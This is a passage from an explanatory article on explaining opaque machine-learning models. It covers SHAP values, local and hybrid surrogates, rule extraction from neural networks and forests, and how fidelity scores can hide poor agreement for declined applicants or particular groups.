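SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations", addresses a different question: how much did each feature move this prediction away from a baseline, such as the average prediction? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take the answer from Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when features are added one at a time, over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit gives the same values. The fit uses on-off versions of the *M* features, where "off" means that the model does not know the feature's value, and each combination with *k* features on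 has the weight

(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *M*. With ten features, a combination with one feature on counts 70 times as much as one with five on. The formula gives infinite weight to the combinations with everything off and everything on, so the fit has to match the model exactly on both, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. LIME's weights depend only on closeness to the original case and come from a rule of thumb, so its fit generally does not produce Shapley values.

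Suppose *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, the input is (4, 5), the average input is (2, 3), and the two features are independent. The average output is then 2 × 3 = 6. Fixing only *x*₁ at its actual value raises the average output to 4 × 3 = 12, fixing only *x*₂ raises it to 2 × 5 = 10, and fixing both gives 20. Adding *x*₁ first therefore raises the output by 6, and adding it second raises it by 10, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. For *x*₂, the increases are 4 and 8, so its value is 6. The explanation splits the output of 20 into the average output of 6, plus 8 for *x*₁ and 6 for *x*₂.

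The weighted fit gives the same answer. It has to start at 6 and add up to 20, so the two values must total 14, and the pair that best fits the single-feature results is 8 and 6. These values are amounts of credit for one prediction, whereas LIME's 5 and 4 in the example are rates of change. They also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature would get 10.

An exact calculation requires every on-off combination of the features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. Software usually samples some of these instead, although faster exact methods exist for tree-based models.

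### Local surrogates that can bend

LIME's linear fit can fail because the model curves or because too few samples are close to the case. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tried to fix both problems with a method called HF-LIME. Standard LIME for tables samples widely and then gives distant points less weight, whereas HF-LIME samples directly from the neighbourhood, a technique from an earlier method called LEMON. It also replaces the straight-line fit with a sum of hinges. A hinge is zero up to some value of a feature and then rises or falls in a straight line, so several hinges together can follow a curve. HF-LIME can also multiply hinges to represent interactions between features.

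Shrestha and colleagues tested this on five tables, with three kinds of opaque model and six neighbourhood widths. For each case, they compared the surrogate's predicted probabilities with the opaque model's at 50,000 nearby points.

| Comparison | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| LEMON compared with LIME | 47.0% |
| HF-LIME compared with LIME | 64.8% |
| HF-LIME compared with LEMON | 32.0% |

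LEMON still fits a straight line, so most of the improvement over LIME comes from better sampling. The comparison with LEMON is therefore a better measure of what the hinges add.

LIME was also a very weak baseline in some of these tests. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its typical error at the default width was 0.985, whereas a surrogate that always predicted a probability of 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5. LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287, so the hinges did not help every time. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the default width is too large to be truly local.

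They consider a hinge model about as interpretable as a linear one, but they measured only its error. In the multiplication example, a product of hinges could reproduce the model exactly around (2, 3), but the explanation would then be the product itself, with no single number for the effect of *x*₁. That may be a better explanation with two features, but with 15 features and many products it could be hard to read.

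### Covering the data with a few local models

Local surrogates for every applicant would give the bank thousands of explanations without showing how the model behaves overall. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observed in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many of these surrogates are redundant, because one that works for one case often works for many others. Their method generates many surrogates, typically 500, and keeps only a few. It works with LIME, SHAP and several other methods, as long as each explanation can predict outputs for new inputs.

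An analyst sets an error tolerance *ε* and the number of models to keep. The coverage of a set *S* is then

(number of inputs for which some model in *S* has an error of at most *ε*) / (number of inputs)

With a tolerance of 1, the surrogate from (2, 3) covers every input in the table for the multiplication example except (4, 5). Adding the surrogate from (4, 5) brings coverage to 100%.

ExplainReduce builds the set one model at a time, always adding the one that raises coverage most. This procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and in the experiments it came close to the best. A second version minimises the average error, and a third, which Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend, balances the two aims.

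They tested the method on 12 datasets. In the main plotted results, as few as five models could match or beat the full set of 500 on new data. In one case, they used only four weighted sums to explain a random forest that distinguished particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. The weights agreed with physical theory. For example, wider jets counted as evidence for gluons.

However, ExplainReduce has to choose which of the five models to use for a new case. It finds the most similar training example and uses the model that fitted that example best. On a dataset about people's incomes, a single linear surrogate for all the data had a lower average error on new cases than this method, even when the method used the full set of local models. The single surrogate was still within the tolerance for only about 60% of new cases. The local models did better on the training data,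 where each case could use whichever model fitted it best, so the problem was probably the choice of model for new cases.

### Hybrid models

In a hybrid model, a readable model decides the cases it can handle and an opaque model decides the rest, whereas a surrogate has no part in the decision. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, built the readable part from two sets of rules. If a case meets any rule in the first set, the prediction is "yes". If it meets only rules in the second, the prediction is "no". If it meets none, the opaque model decides. They call the share of cases that the readable part handles the model's transparency.

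When the readable part of a hybrid model handles a case, its rule is the actual reason for the decision, as with any interpretable model. The hybrid loses no accuracy if the readable part is as accurate as the opaque model on the cases it handles, even if it would do badly on the others.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, adapted the rule-list algorithm CORELS to build hybrids with a minimum transparency that the user chooses. They tested it on three datasets. On the two about income and employment, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the opaque model alone. One hybrid for predicting whether people in Texas had jobs used only four rules before passing the remaining cases to the opaque model. The first rule predicted that older women did not have jobs, and another predicted that husbands and wives without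 a disability did. The rules decided 73.0% of the test cases, and the whole hybrid was right 73.7% of the time.

On the third dataset, the Florida criminal-justice data, three rules decided 42.7% of cases, and the hybrid was right 68.1% of the time, more often than the opaque model alone. Ferry and colleagues think simple rules can reduce overfitting by handling cases for which the opaque model is needlessly complex. Their theory predicts a best level of transparency, but it assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, and they caution against using the theory to choose the level in practice.

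*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of small decision trees. Each leaf either makes a prediction or passes its cases to the next tree, and the last tree can pass them to an opaque model. Training minimises the sum of the number of errors, a penalty for each split, and a penalty *η* for each case that reaches the opaque model. If *η* is 0.05, a leaf in the last tree should pass on its cases only if the opaque model's error rate on them is more than five percentage points lower than the leaf's own.

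However, the opaque model may have overfitted the training data, which would make it look better than it is. A hybrid would then send it the cases whose answers it has memorised. To reduce this risk, Heile and colleagues retrain the opaque model at each stage, giving most weight to the cases the trees have passed to it and some weight to similar cases.

They compared their hybrids with XGBoost, which also served as the opaque part. These are some of the accuracies when the trees passed on at most 25% of cases:

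| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Bicycle rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the loan data, the single tree was about as accurate as XGBoost, given the variation between runs, so a hybrid was hardly necessary. The hybrid closed most or all of the accuracy gap on the next three datasets, but only about half of it on the last. Across all 25 datasets, hybrids needed to pass on up to about 40% of cases to come within 2% of XGBoost's accuracy. Matching the newest tabular foundation models might require passing on more.

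If the trees pass 25% of the bank's 10,000 applicants to the opaque model, the bank still needs another way to explain those 2,500 decisions. Wang and Lin suggest using an ordinary explanation method for them. But the trees passed these cases on because they could not match the opaque model's accuracy without growing too large. A small tree that closely imitated the opaque model would have been nearly as accurate, so a small global surrogate is likely to have low fidelity on these cases. A local surrogate might still work for individual applicants.

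## How are rules extracted from a trained model?

Some rule-extraction methods only query the trained model, as ordinary surrogates do, while others use its weights or internal structure. Methods that use the structure can sometimes produce rules that match the model on every input, but there are often too many rules to read.

### Kinds of method and criteria for rules

A neural network consists of units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the standard classification of extraction methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), based mainly on how much use a method makes of those units:

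- A decompositional method works out a rule for each unit from its weights, then combines the units' rules into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs.
- A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its answers. A global surrogate tree is an example.
- An eclectic method examines the units but writes rules that go straight from inputs to outputs.

The classification also covers the form of the rules, how much computation the method needs, and whether the method works on any network or only on networks with a special design or training.

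Andrews and colleagues judged the rules themselves by their accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) define these criteria in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers. Accuracy and fidelity have their usual meanings. Consistency is how far the rules' predictions stay the same when someone retrains the network. Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the rules, which researchers usually measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, the share of inputs that at least one rule covers.

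Consistency can conflict with fidelity. If the bank trains its network twice and the two versions classify some applicants differently, rules that are faithful to each version must also classify those applicants differently. Counting conditions is also a crude measure of comprehensibility, because it doesn't test whether readers understand the rules.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and interest then declined until deep learning revived it. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

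### Reading a rule from one unit

Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −3. Every true input adds 2 to the total, and the unit fires if the total is above zero:

| Number of true inputs | Total | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | No |
| 1 | −1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The unit fires when at least two inputs are true, which gives the rule "2 of {*a*, *b*, *c*}". Rules of this form are called M-of-N rules.

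The unit could also have a fourth input, *d*, with a weight of 0.5. If one of the other inputs is true, *d* raises the total from −1 to −0.5, which is still too low for the unit to fire. If two are true, the unit fires without *d*. Since *d* never changes the outcome, the rule can leave it out.

Leaving out several inputs with small weights is riskier. Three inputs with weights of 0.5 each can together add 1.5, enough to make the unit fire when only one of *a*, *b* and *c* is true. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, attribute most of the differences between extracted rules and their networks to such cumulative effects.

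The example also depends on the unit being either on or off. Many networks instead use a logistic unit, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the total increases. With two of the main inputs true, *d* would raise that output from 0.73 to 0.82, which would change the input to later layers. The rule is accurate only if the unit's output is nearly always close to 0 or 1, as Towell and Shavlik assume.

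### Why M-of-N rules save space

The simplest decompositional algorithm looks for every combination of inputs that guarantees a unit fires. For the unit above, it would find "*a* and *b*", "*a* and *c*", and "*b* and *c*". The number of combinations to check doubles with each extra input, so Towell and Shavlik had to restrict the search. They still extracted about 300 rules for each of two molecular biology tasks. They noticed that many of these were fragments of a single M-of-N rule. In one example, four rules amounted to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

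Writing an M-of-N rule as plain conjunctions takes one conjunction for every way of choosing *M* conditions from *N*. A "2 of 3" rule becomes 3 conjunctions, a "5 of 10" rule becomes 252, and a "10 of 20" rule becomes 184,756.

Adding layers multiplies the number of conjunctions needed. Suppose three units each apply a 2-of-3 rule to their own three inputs, and a fourth unit fires when at least two of those units do. Four M-of-N rules describe this network. Describing it without them takes 27 conjunctions of the original inputs, because there are 3 ways to choose two of the three units and 3 × 3 ways to choose a pair of inputs for each. If another 2-of-3 unit combines three such networks, the result needs 3 × 27², or 2,187, conjunctions, compared with 13 M-of-N rules.

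However, trying every possible M-of-N rule would also take too long. Alexander and Mozer calculate in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* that a unit with ten inputs could have any of 393,660 such rules, and a unit with 20 inputs could have any of more than 46 billion. Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, MofN, uses the weights to avoid this search:

1. For each unit, group the inputs that have similar weights.
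2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit fires, or that makes no difference on any training example.
4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed, to correct errors that the earlier steps introduced.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Simplify this to an M-of-N rule where possible.

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates the steps with a unit that has seven inputs. Three of them (A, C and F) have weights of about 6.1, and the other four have weights of about 1.1. The unit activates when the weights of its active inputs total more than 10.9. One large weight and all four small ones total only 10.5, while two large weights total 12.2. The small weights therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "2 of {A, C, F}".

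Towell and Shavlik tested their algorithm on networks that recognised particular sites in DNA. On new examples, the extracted rules made about as few errors as the networks. In earlier tests the rules had been more accurate than the networks, probably because the simplification reduced overfitting. Higher accuracy is welcome if the rules will replace the network, but less so if they are meant to explain it. Towell and Shavlik also admitted that the rules for one task were "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the 3,000 connections they came from.

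The algorithm was easier to apply to Towell and Shavlik's networks than it would be to the bank's, because they built theirs from rules that biologists had already written. Most units therefore started with a known meaning and kept it during training. Towell and Shavlik warned that networks that don't start from such rules violate the algorithm's assumptions.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) removes the approximation by changing the network. The network's units compute operations from a logic in which statements can be partly true. If every unit meets a certain condition, the network is equivalent to a logical formula. Otherwise, the method uses an approximation and measures how close it is. A bank that used such a network could read its formula directly, but it would have to adopt this kind of network and check whether doing so reduced accuracy.

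### TREPAN

TREPAN, the 1990s algorithm that builds a tree from a network's answers, is pedagogical. It uses no weights, so it would work equally well on a random forest or, in principle, a robot's policy. Craven and Shavlik designed it to spend its queries where the tree most needs them:

1. Label the training examples with the network's answers, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where another question could improve fidelity most. Its score is the share of cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree.
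3. Generate more examples that would reach this leaf, and ask the network to label them. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.
4. Find the single question that best separates the network's answers, then try to extend it to an M-of-N question. At each step, the algorithm can add a condition, or add one and also raise the number that must be true.
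5. Split the leaf. If the network almost always gives the same answer in one of the new leaves, stop splitting that leaf.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches its size limit.

For example, suppose 40% of applicants reach one leaf, where the tree disagrees with the network on 5% of them, and 10% reach another, where it disagrees on 30%. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN splits the second leaf. It might use an M-of-N test there, such as whether at least two of these are true: debts above 40% of income, a missed payment in the past year, and a credit history shorter than two years.

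TREPAN generates an example by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the leaf. Like other kinds of independent sampling, this can produce impossible applicants.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm that learned from the true outcomes. They limited TREPAN to 15 questions:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
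|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

On all four tasks, the tree trained on the network's labels was more accurate than the tree trained on the true outcomes, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The network could supply TREPAN with any number of labels, without the noise in the real data.

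The trees varied in how well they explained the networks. On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network on about one case in seven, and it matched the true outcomes more often than it matched the network. TREPAN's trees also look smaller than they are, because one M-of-N question can contain several conditions. The promoter tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 compared with 11.2). TREPAN's tree had far fewer conditions than C4.5's only on protein-coding DNA (36 compared with 155).

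The networks were small by current standards, with at most one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) of up to 40 units.

### Rules from deep networks

A decompositional method for a deep network has to trace its rules from the last layer back to the inputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes how DeepRED, a method from 2016, extracts rules for each layer and then merges them. DeepRED first builds a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer and might give the rule "if unit 5 is above 0.3 and unit 9 is below 0.7, refuse". It then replaces each condition with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the original inputs.

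Replacing conditions with rules can rapidly increase the total number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be replaced by any of four rules. Combining one replacement for each condition turns the original rule into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each of those has nine conditions, and each condition again has four replacements, the next layer produces 64 × 4⁹, or about 17 million rules, before the algorithm removes duplicates and contradictions.

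Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, it learns a separate set of rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's units. It then replaces each rule as a whole, by recording whether all the rule's conditions hold for each training example and learning new rules that predict this from the original inputs. If that takes four rules, the original rule becomes four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE pools the resulting rules from all the layers and predicts by a vote among them.

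They compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with PedC5.0, a simple pedagogical method that labels the training examples with the network's answers and fits an ordinary decision tree. The table shows fidelity, number of rules and running time on a laptop from 2016:

| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
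| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
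| Recognising letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE was clearly better than DeepRED, which did no better than guessing when classifying the 26 letters. On the larger datasets, most settings of DeepRED ran past the six-hour limit, so the experimenters had to prune its rules heavily. The number of rules DeepRED produced also varied greatly when they repeated the test on different parts of the data.

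Decompositional methods do less well in the comparison with PedC5.0. On the four medical and physics tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points higher, and it used about two to ten times as many rules. On letters, its fidelity was lower than PedC5.0's. Including the original inputs as an extra layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7%, but this took 1,842 rules, which still disagreed with the network on about a third of the letters. The network was right 95% of the time.

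On the tissue-type task, 91.3% of patients belonged to one class. Every rule set was less accurate than always predicting that class, so the fidelity scores of about 89% are not very informative. On AUC, a more useful measure here, ECLAIRE scored 77.4% and PedC5.0 scored 72.5%.

ECLAIRE had a large advantage only on the exclusive-or task. Each example had ten random numbers, and the answer depended on whether exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. PedC5.0, which chooses one split at a time, always predicted the same answer. The network's hidden units had already combined the two relevant numbers, so ECLAIRE could split on that combination. But a pedagogical method that compared whole trees, as GOSDT does, might have found the right tree.

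Using only half the training examples cut both the number of rules ECLAIRE extracted and its running time by about half, and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

Engineers sometimes extract rules to run a model with fewer computing resources rather than to explain it. *Bern2Edge* (2026) converts networks built from polynomials into rules for small, low-power chips. On an income dataset, one of its rule networks was 82.59% accurate. It used 30 of the chip's arithmetic blocks, and this number stayed the same for wider networks. A direct implementation of the widest network used 301. Since the rules replace the network here, their accuracy matters more than their fidelity.

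### Born-again trees

Exact extraction is easier for a random forest than for a neural network. Every tree in the bank's forest compares features with thresholds, such as an income of $40,000. The thresholds from all the trees divide each feature's range into intervals, and a combination of one interval per feature forms a box. Every applicant in a box falls on the same side of every threshold, so the forest makes the same prediction for all of them. Since the number of boxes is finite, a single tree can reproduce the forest exactly.

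Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest such tree. If the forest gives one answer throughout a region, the tree needs no questions there. Otherwise, the fewest questions that will settle every case in the region is

depth(region) = 1 + min over thresholds of max(depth(one side), depth(other side))

The algorithm solves this problem for smaller and smaller regions. It stores each result so that it never solves the same region twice, and it skips thresholds that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. Another version minimises the number of leaves instead of the depth.

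The number of boxes can be huge. Ten features with nine thresholds each make ten billion boxes. Vidal and colleagues kept the problem manageable by sorting each numerical feature into ten bins and using forests of only ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. These are the average numbers of leaves on their six datasets:

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
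|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

On three datasets, a single tree could reproduce the forest exactly with fewer leaves. On the other three, even the smallest exact tree had several times as many leaves as the forest. Finding the smallest tree took about 23 minutes for the breast cancer dataset and less than 20 seconds for each of the others, and the time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still matches the forest exactly but does not guarantee the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20% more leaves on average, and it processed the MiniBooNE data, which has 50 features, in under a minute.

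Many branches of the exact trees covered boxes that contained no training examples, sometimes because they described an impossible case, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues pruned every split that had no training examples on one side, which reduced the average tree from 567 leaves to 33. Average accuracy on new cases fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%.

Pruning cannot change the tree's answer for any training example, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on other cases. Vidal and colleagues reported the pruned trees' accuracy but not how often they agreed with the forest on new cases. Any disagreements would involve people unlike anyone in the training data, and for the bank, those might be the applicants whose refusals most need checking.

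More recent methods make a similar compromise in a more controlled way. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that keeps only some of a forest's trees and changes how much each vote counts, so that the smaller forest still gives the same answer to every input. The algorithm finds an input on which the two forests give different answers, adjusts the votes to correct it, and repeats until there are no such inputs. In 2026, Yajima and Matsui relaxed the requirement so that the answers have to match only on realistic inputs. Akkerman and colleagues also excluded inputs for which the original forest's prediction was uncertain. Each method produces a smaller forest, which may still be too large to read.

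### The difficulty of finding and checking rules

Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even checking whether a given tree always agrees with a forest is NP-hard.

Neural networks have the same problem. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the extracted rule is "if debts exceed 40% of income, the network refuses". Finding one applicant with debts above that level whom the network accepts is enough to disprove the rule, and such a counterexample can be checked quickly. But the paper shows that confirming that no such applicant exists is co-NP-complete, so no known method can always do it quickly. This holds for both M-of-N rules and simpler ones.

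In the proof, Wurm turns a logic puzzle, a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, into a network whose output reaches 1 if and only if some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way of checking rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

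In the 1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced an extraction method based on the range of values each unit can take, and Craven and Shavlik noted that this method could check M-of-N rules against a network. Yet Wurm, writing later, believed that nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. For born-again trees, for example, the algorithm usually found the smallest tree within seconds. Sampling can also give a good estimate of how often a rule fails, though it cannot prove that the rule never fails.

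### Why exact rules can be unreadable

A rule set can also be exact but useless to a reader. Suppose a forest has 21 trees, each with one yes-or-no test on a different feature, and approves an applicant if at least 11 trees vote yes. The forest has 42 leaves in total, and "at least 11 of 21 yes votes" describes it in one line. A single decision tree that tests one feature at a time would need 705,432 leaves to match it, and a list of plain conjunctions would need 352,716 rules for the approvals alone. The readability of an exact copy therefore depends greatly on the kinds of rules it can use.

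A deep network may have no short description in any familiar form. A ReLU unit is either active or inactive, and as long as every unit stays in the same state, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into regions and uses one weighted sum in each. An exact set of rules might have to describe these regions one by one.

The number of regions can grow very quickly with depth. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, whose layers each apply the function

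*t*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − ½)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Each layer applies it once, using only two ReLU units. Two layers give two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. If the network outputs "yes" whenever the final value is above ½, a ten-layer network outputs "yes" on 512 separate intervals of *x*. Describing its 20 units therefore takes 512 rules of the form "if *x* is between these two values". A network with 20 layers would take 524,288 rules.

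Few trained networks are likely to be this intricate, but even ordinary ones could have a huge number of regions. The network in the MAGIC test had ten inputs and 64 units in its first layer, and that layer alone could divide the space of possible inputs into as many as 184 billion regions, though the true number may be far smaller. Many neighbouring regions also lead to the same decision, so rules about decisions can merge them.

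The boundaries between regions are also usually slanted. For example, a network might reject applicants whose debts exceed half their income. A tree that tests debts and income separately can only approximate this boundary with a series of steps, and finer steps require more leaves. An "oblique" rule, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can represent the boundary exactly. But a long list of oblique rules with ten features in every sum would not be much easier to understand than the network.

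The bank may not need to read all the rules to explain one decision. The shallowest exact tree for the breast cancer data had 2,279 leaves on average, but no patient's path had more than about 12 or 13 conditions. The conditions on a patient's path guarantee the forest's prediction, because the forest makes the same prediction for everyone who meets them. Other explanations can also be correct, because a different exact tree could use different conditions for the same patient.

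## How faithful are proxies, and what does a fidelity score miss?

Proxies often agree with the opaque model on more than 85% or 90% of cases. But a high average can hide poor agreement for the people who most need an explanation. Agreement on outputs also doesn't show that the proxy and the model rely on the same inputs.

### Measures of fidelity

For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is usually how often the proxy and the opaque model agree. If the opaque model *f* produces a score, such as a 70% chance of repayment, the usual measure of the error of the proxy *g* is the average squared difference:

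*D*(*g*) = average of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²

These measures can conflict. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a chance above 50%. If the network gives 51% and the proxy gives 99%, they agree on the decision, although their scores are 48 points apart. If the network gives 49% and the proxy gives 51%, they disagree on the decision, although their scores are only 2 points apart.

Researchers often convert squared error into R², which does not depend on the units:

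R² = 1 − *D*(*g*) / (variance of *f*(*x*))

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a proxy that does no better than always giving the network's average output. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses a more general version, in which any simple predictor *r* can serve as the baseline:

skill = 1 − *D*(*g*) / *D*(*r*)

All of these measures are averages, so they depend on which inputs are averaged. For a local surrogate, these are inputs near one case, and the width of that neighbourhood can greatly change the result. When Shrestha and colleagues used LIME to explain a neural network trained on diabetes data, the surrogate's typical error was 0.018 in the narrowest neighbourhood and 0.465 in the widest.

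### Declined applicants

Suppose the bank's network declines 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the bank owes those 100 people an explanation. A proxy that approves everyone agrees with the network on 900 applicants, so it has 90% fidelity, but it cannot explain a single refusal. A better proxy agrees on 960 applicants. How useful it is depends on who the other 40 are:

| Proxy | Overall agreement | Agreement on the 100 declined | Agreement on the 900 approved |
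|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| All 40 disagreements among the declined | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| Disagreements spread evenly | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| All 40 disagreements among the approved | 96% | 100% | 95.6% |

In the second row, the proxy gives the right output for only 60% of the people owed an explanation. In the last row, it refuses everyone the network refused, but 40 of its 140 refusals are of people the network approved.

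With "approve everyone" as the baseline, the first proxy has a skill score of zero, which shows that it is useless. But the other three proxies all score 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, although one disagrees with the network on 40 declined applicants and another disagrees on none of them. The bank should therefore report agreement separately for the applicants its network declined and those it approved.

### Errors close to the case

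Averages can mislead in a similar way when a surrogate is supposed to explain one case. Burger trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. Around each point, he fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs, then compared the two models on fresh points nearby:

| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Squared error | Skill |
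|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| More than 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All test points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's squared error close to the case was about twice its overall squared error. At the case itself, its probability was off by 19 percentage points on average. The overall score looked better because most test points were far from the case, where the network was easier to imitate.

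This was a hard test, since a network's output often changes quickly near its decision boundary. A surrogate for an applicant whom the network rejects by a wide margin might match the network much more closely. But borderline applicants may benefit most from an accurate explanation, because a small change could reverse their result.

### Gaps between groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured whether proxies were equally faithful for people of different sexes or races. They used four datasets and explained both a neural network and a logistic regression on each. For the neural network, the table shows how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average, in percentage points:

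| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME | GAM | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps were small, but those on the bar exam data were large, even though LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% in every test. The group with the lowest fidelity was sometimes the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. The sex with the lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

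SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, but only because its values always add up to the model's output. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP or LIME to fewer features, which makes an explanation easier to read, the gaps grew. Giving more weight to the cases LIME got wrong narrowed its gaps on three of the four datasets without closing them. Balancing the groups in the tree's training data did not help much on most datasets.

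Even a proxy with equal fidelity for every group can mislead someone checking the network for bias. Suppose the network approves 80% of men and 70% of women. A proxy agrees with it on 95% of each group, but its errors are all false refusals for men and all false approvals for women. The proxy then approves 75% of both groups, and the network's 10-point gap disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, in general, the proxy misstates the gap in approval rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, with false approvals counted as positive and false refusals as negative.

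### A faithful surrogate that predicts badly

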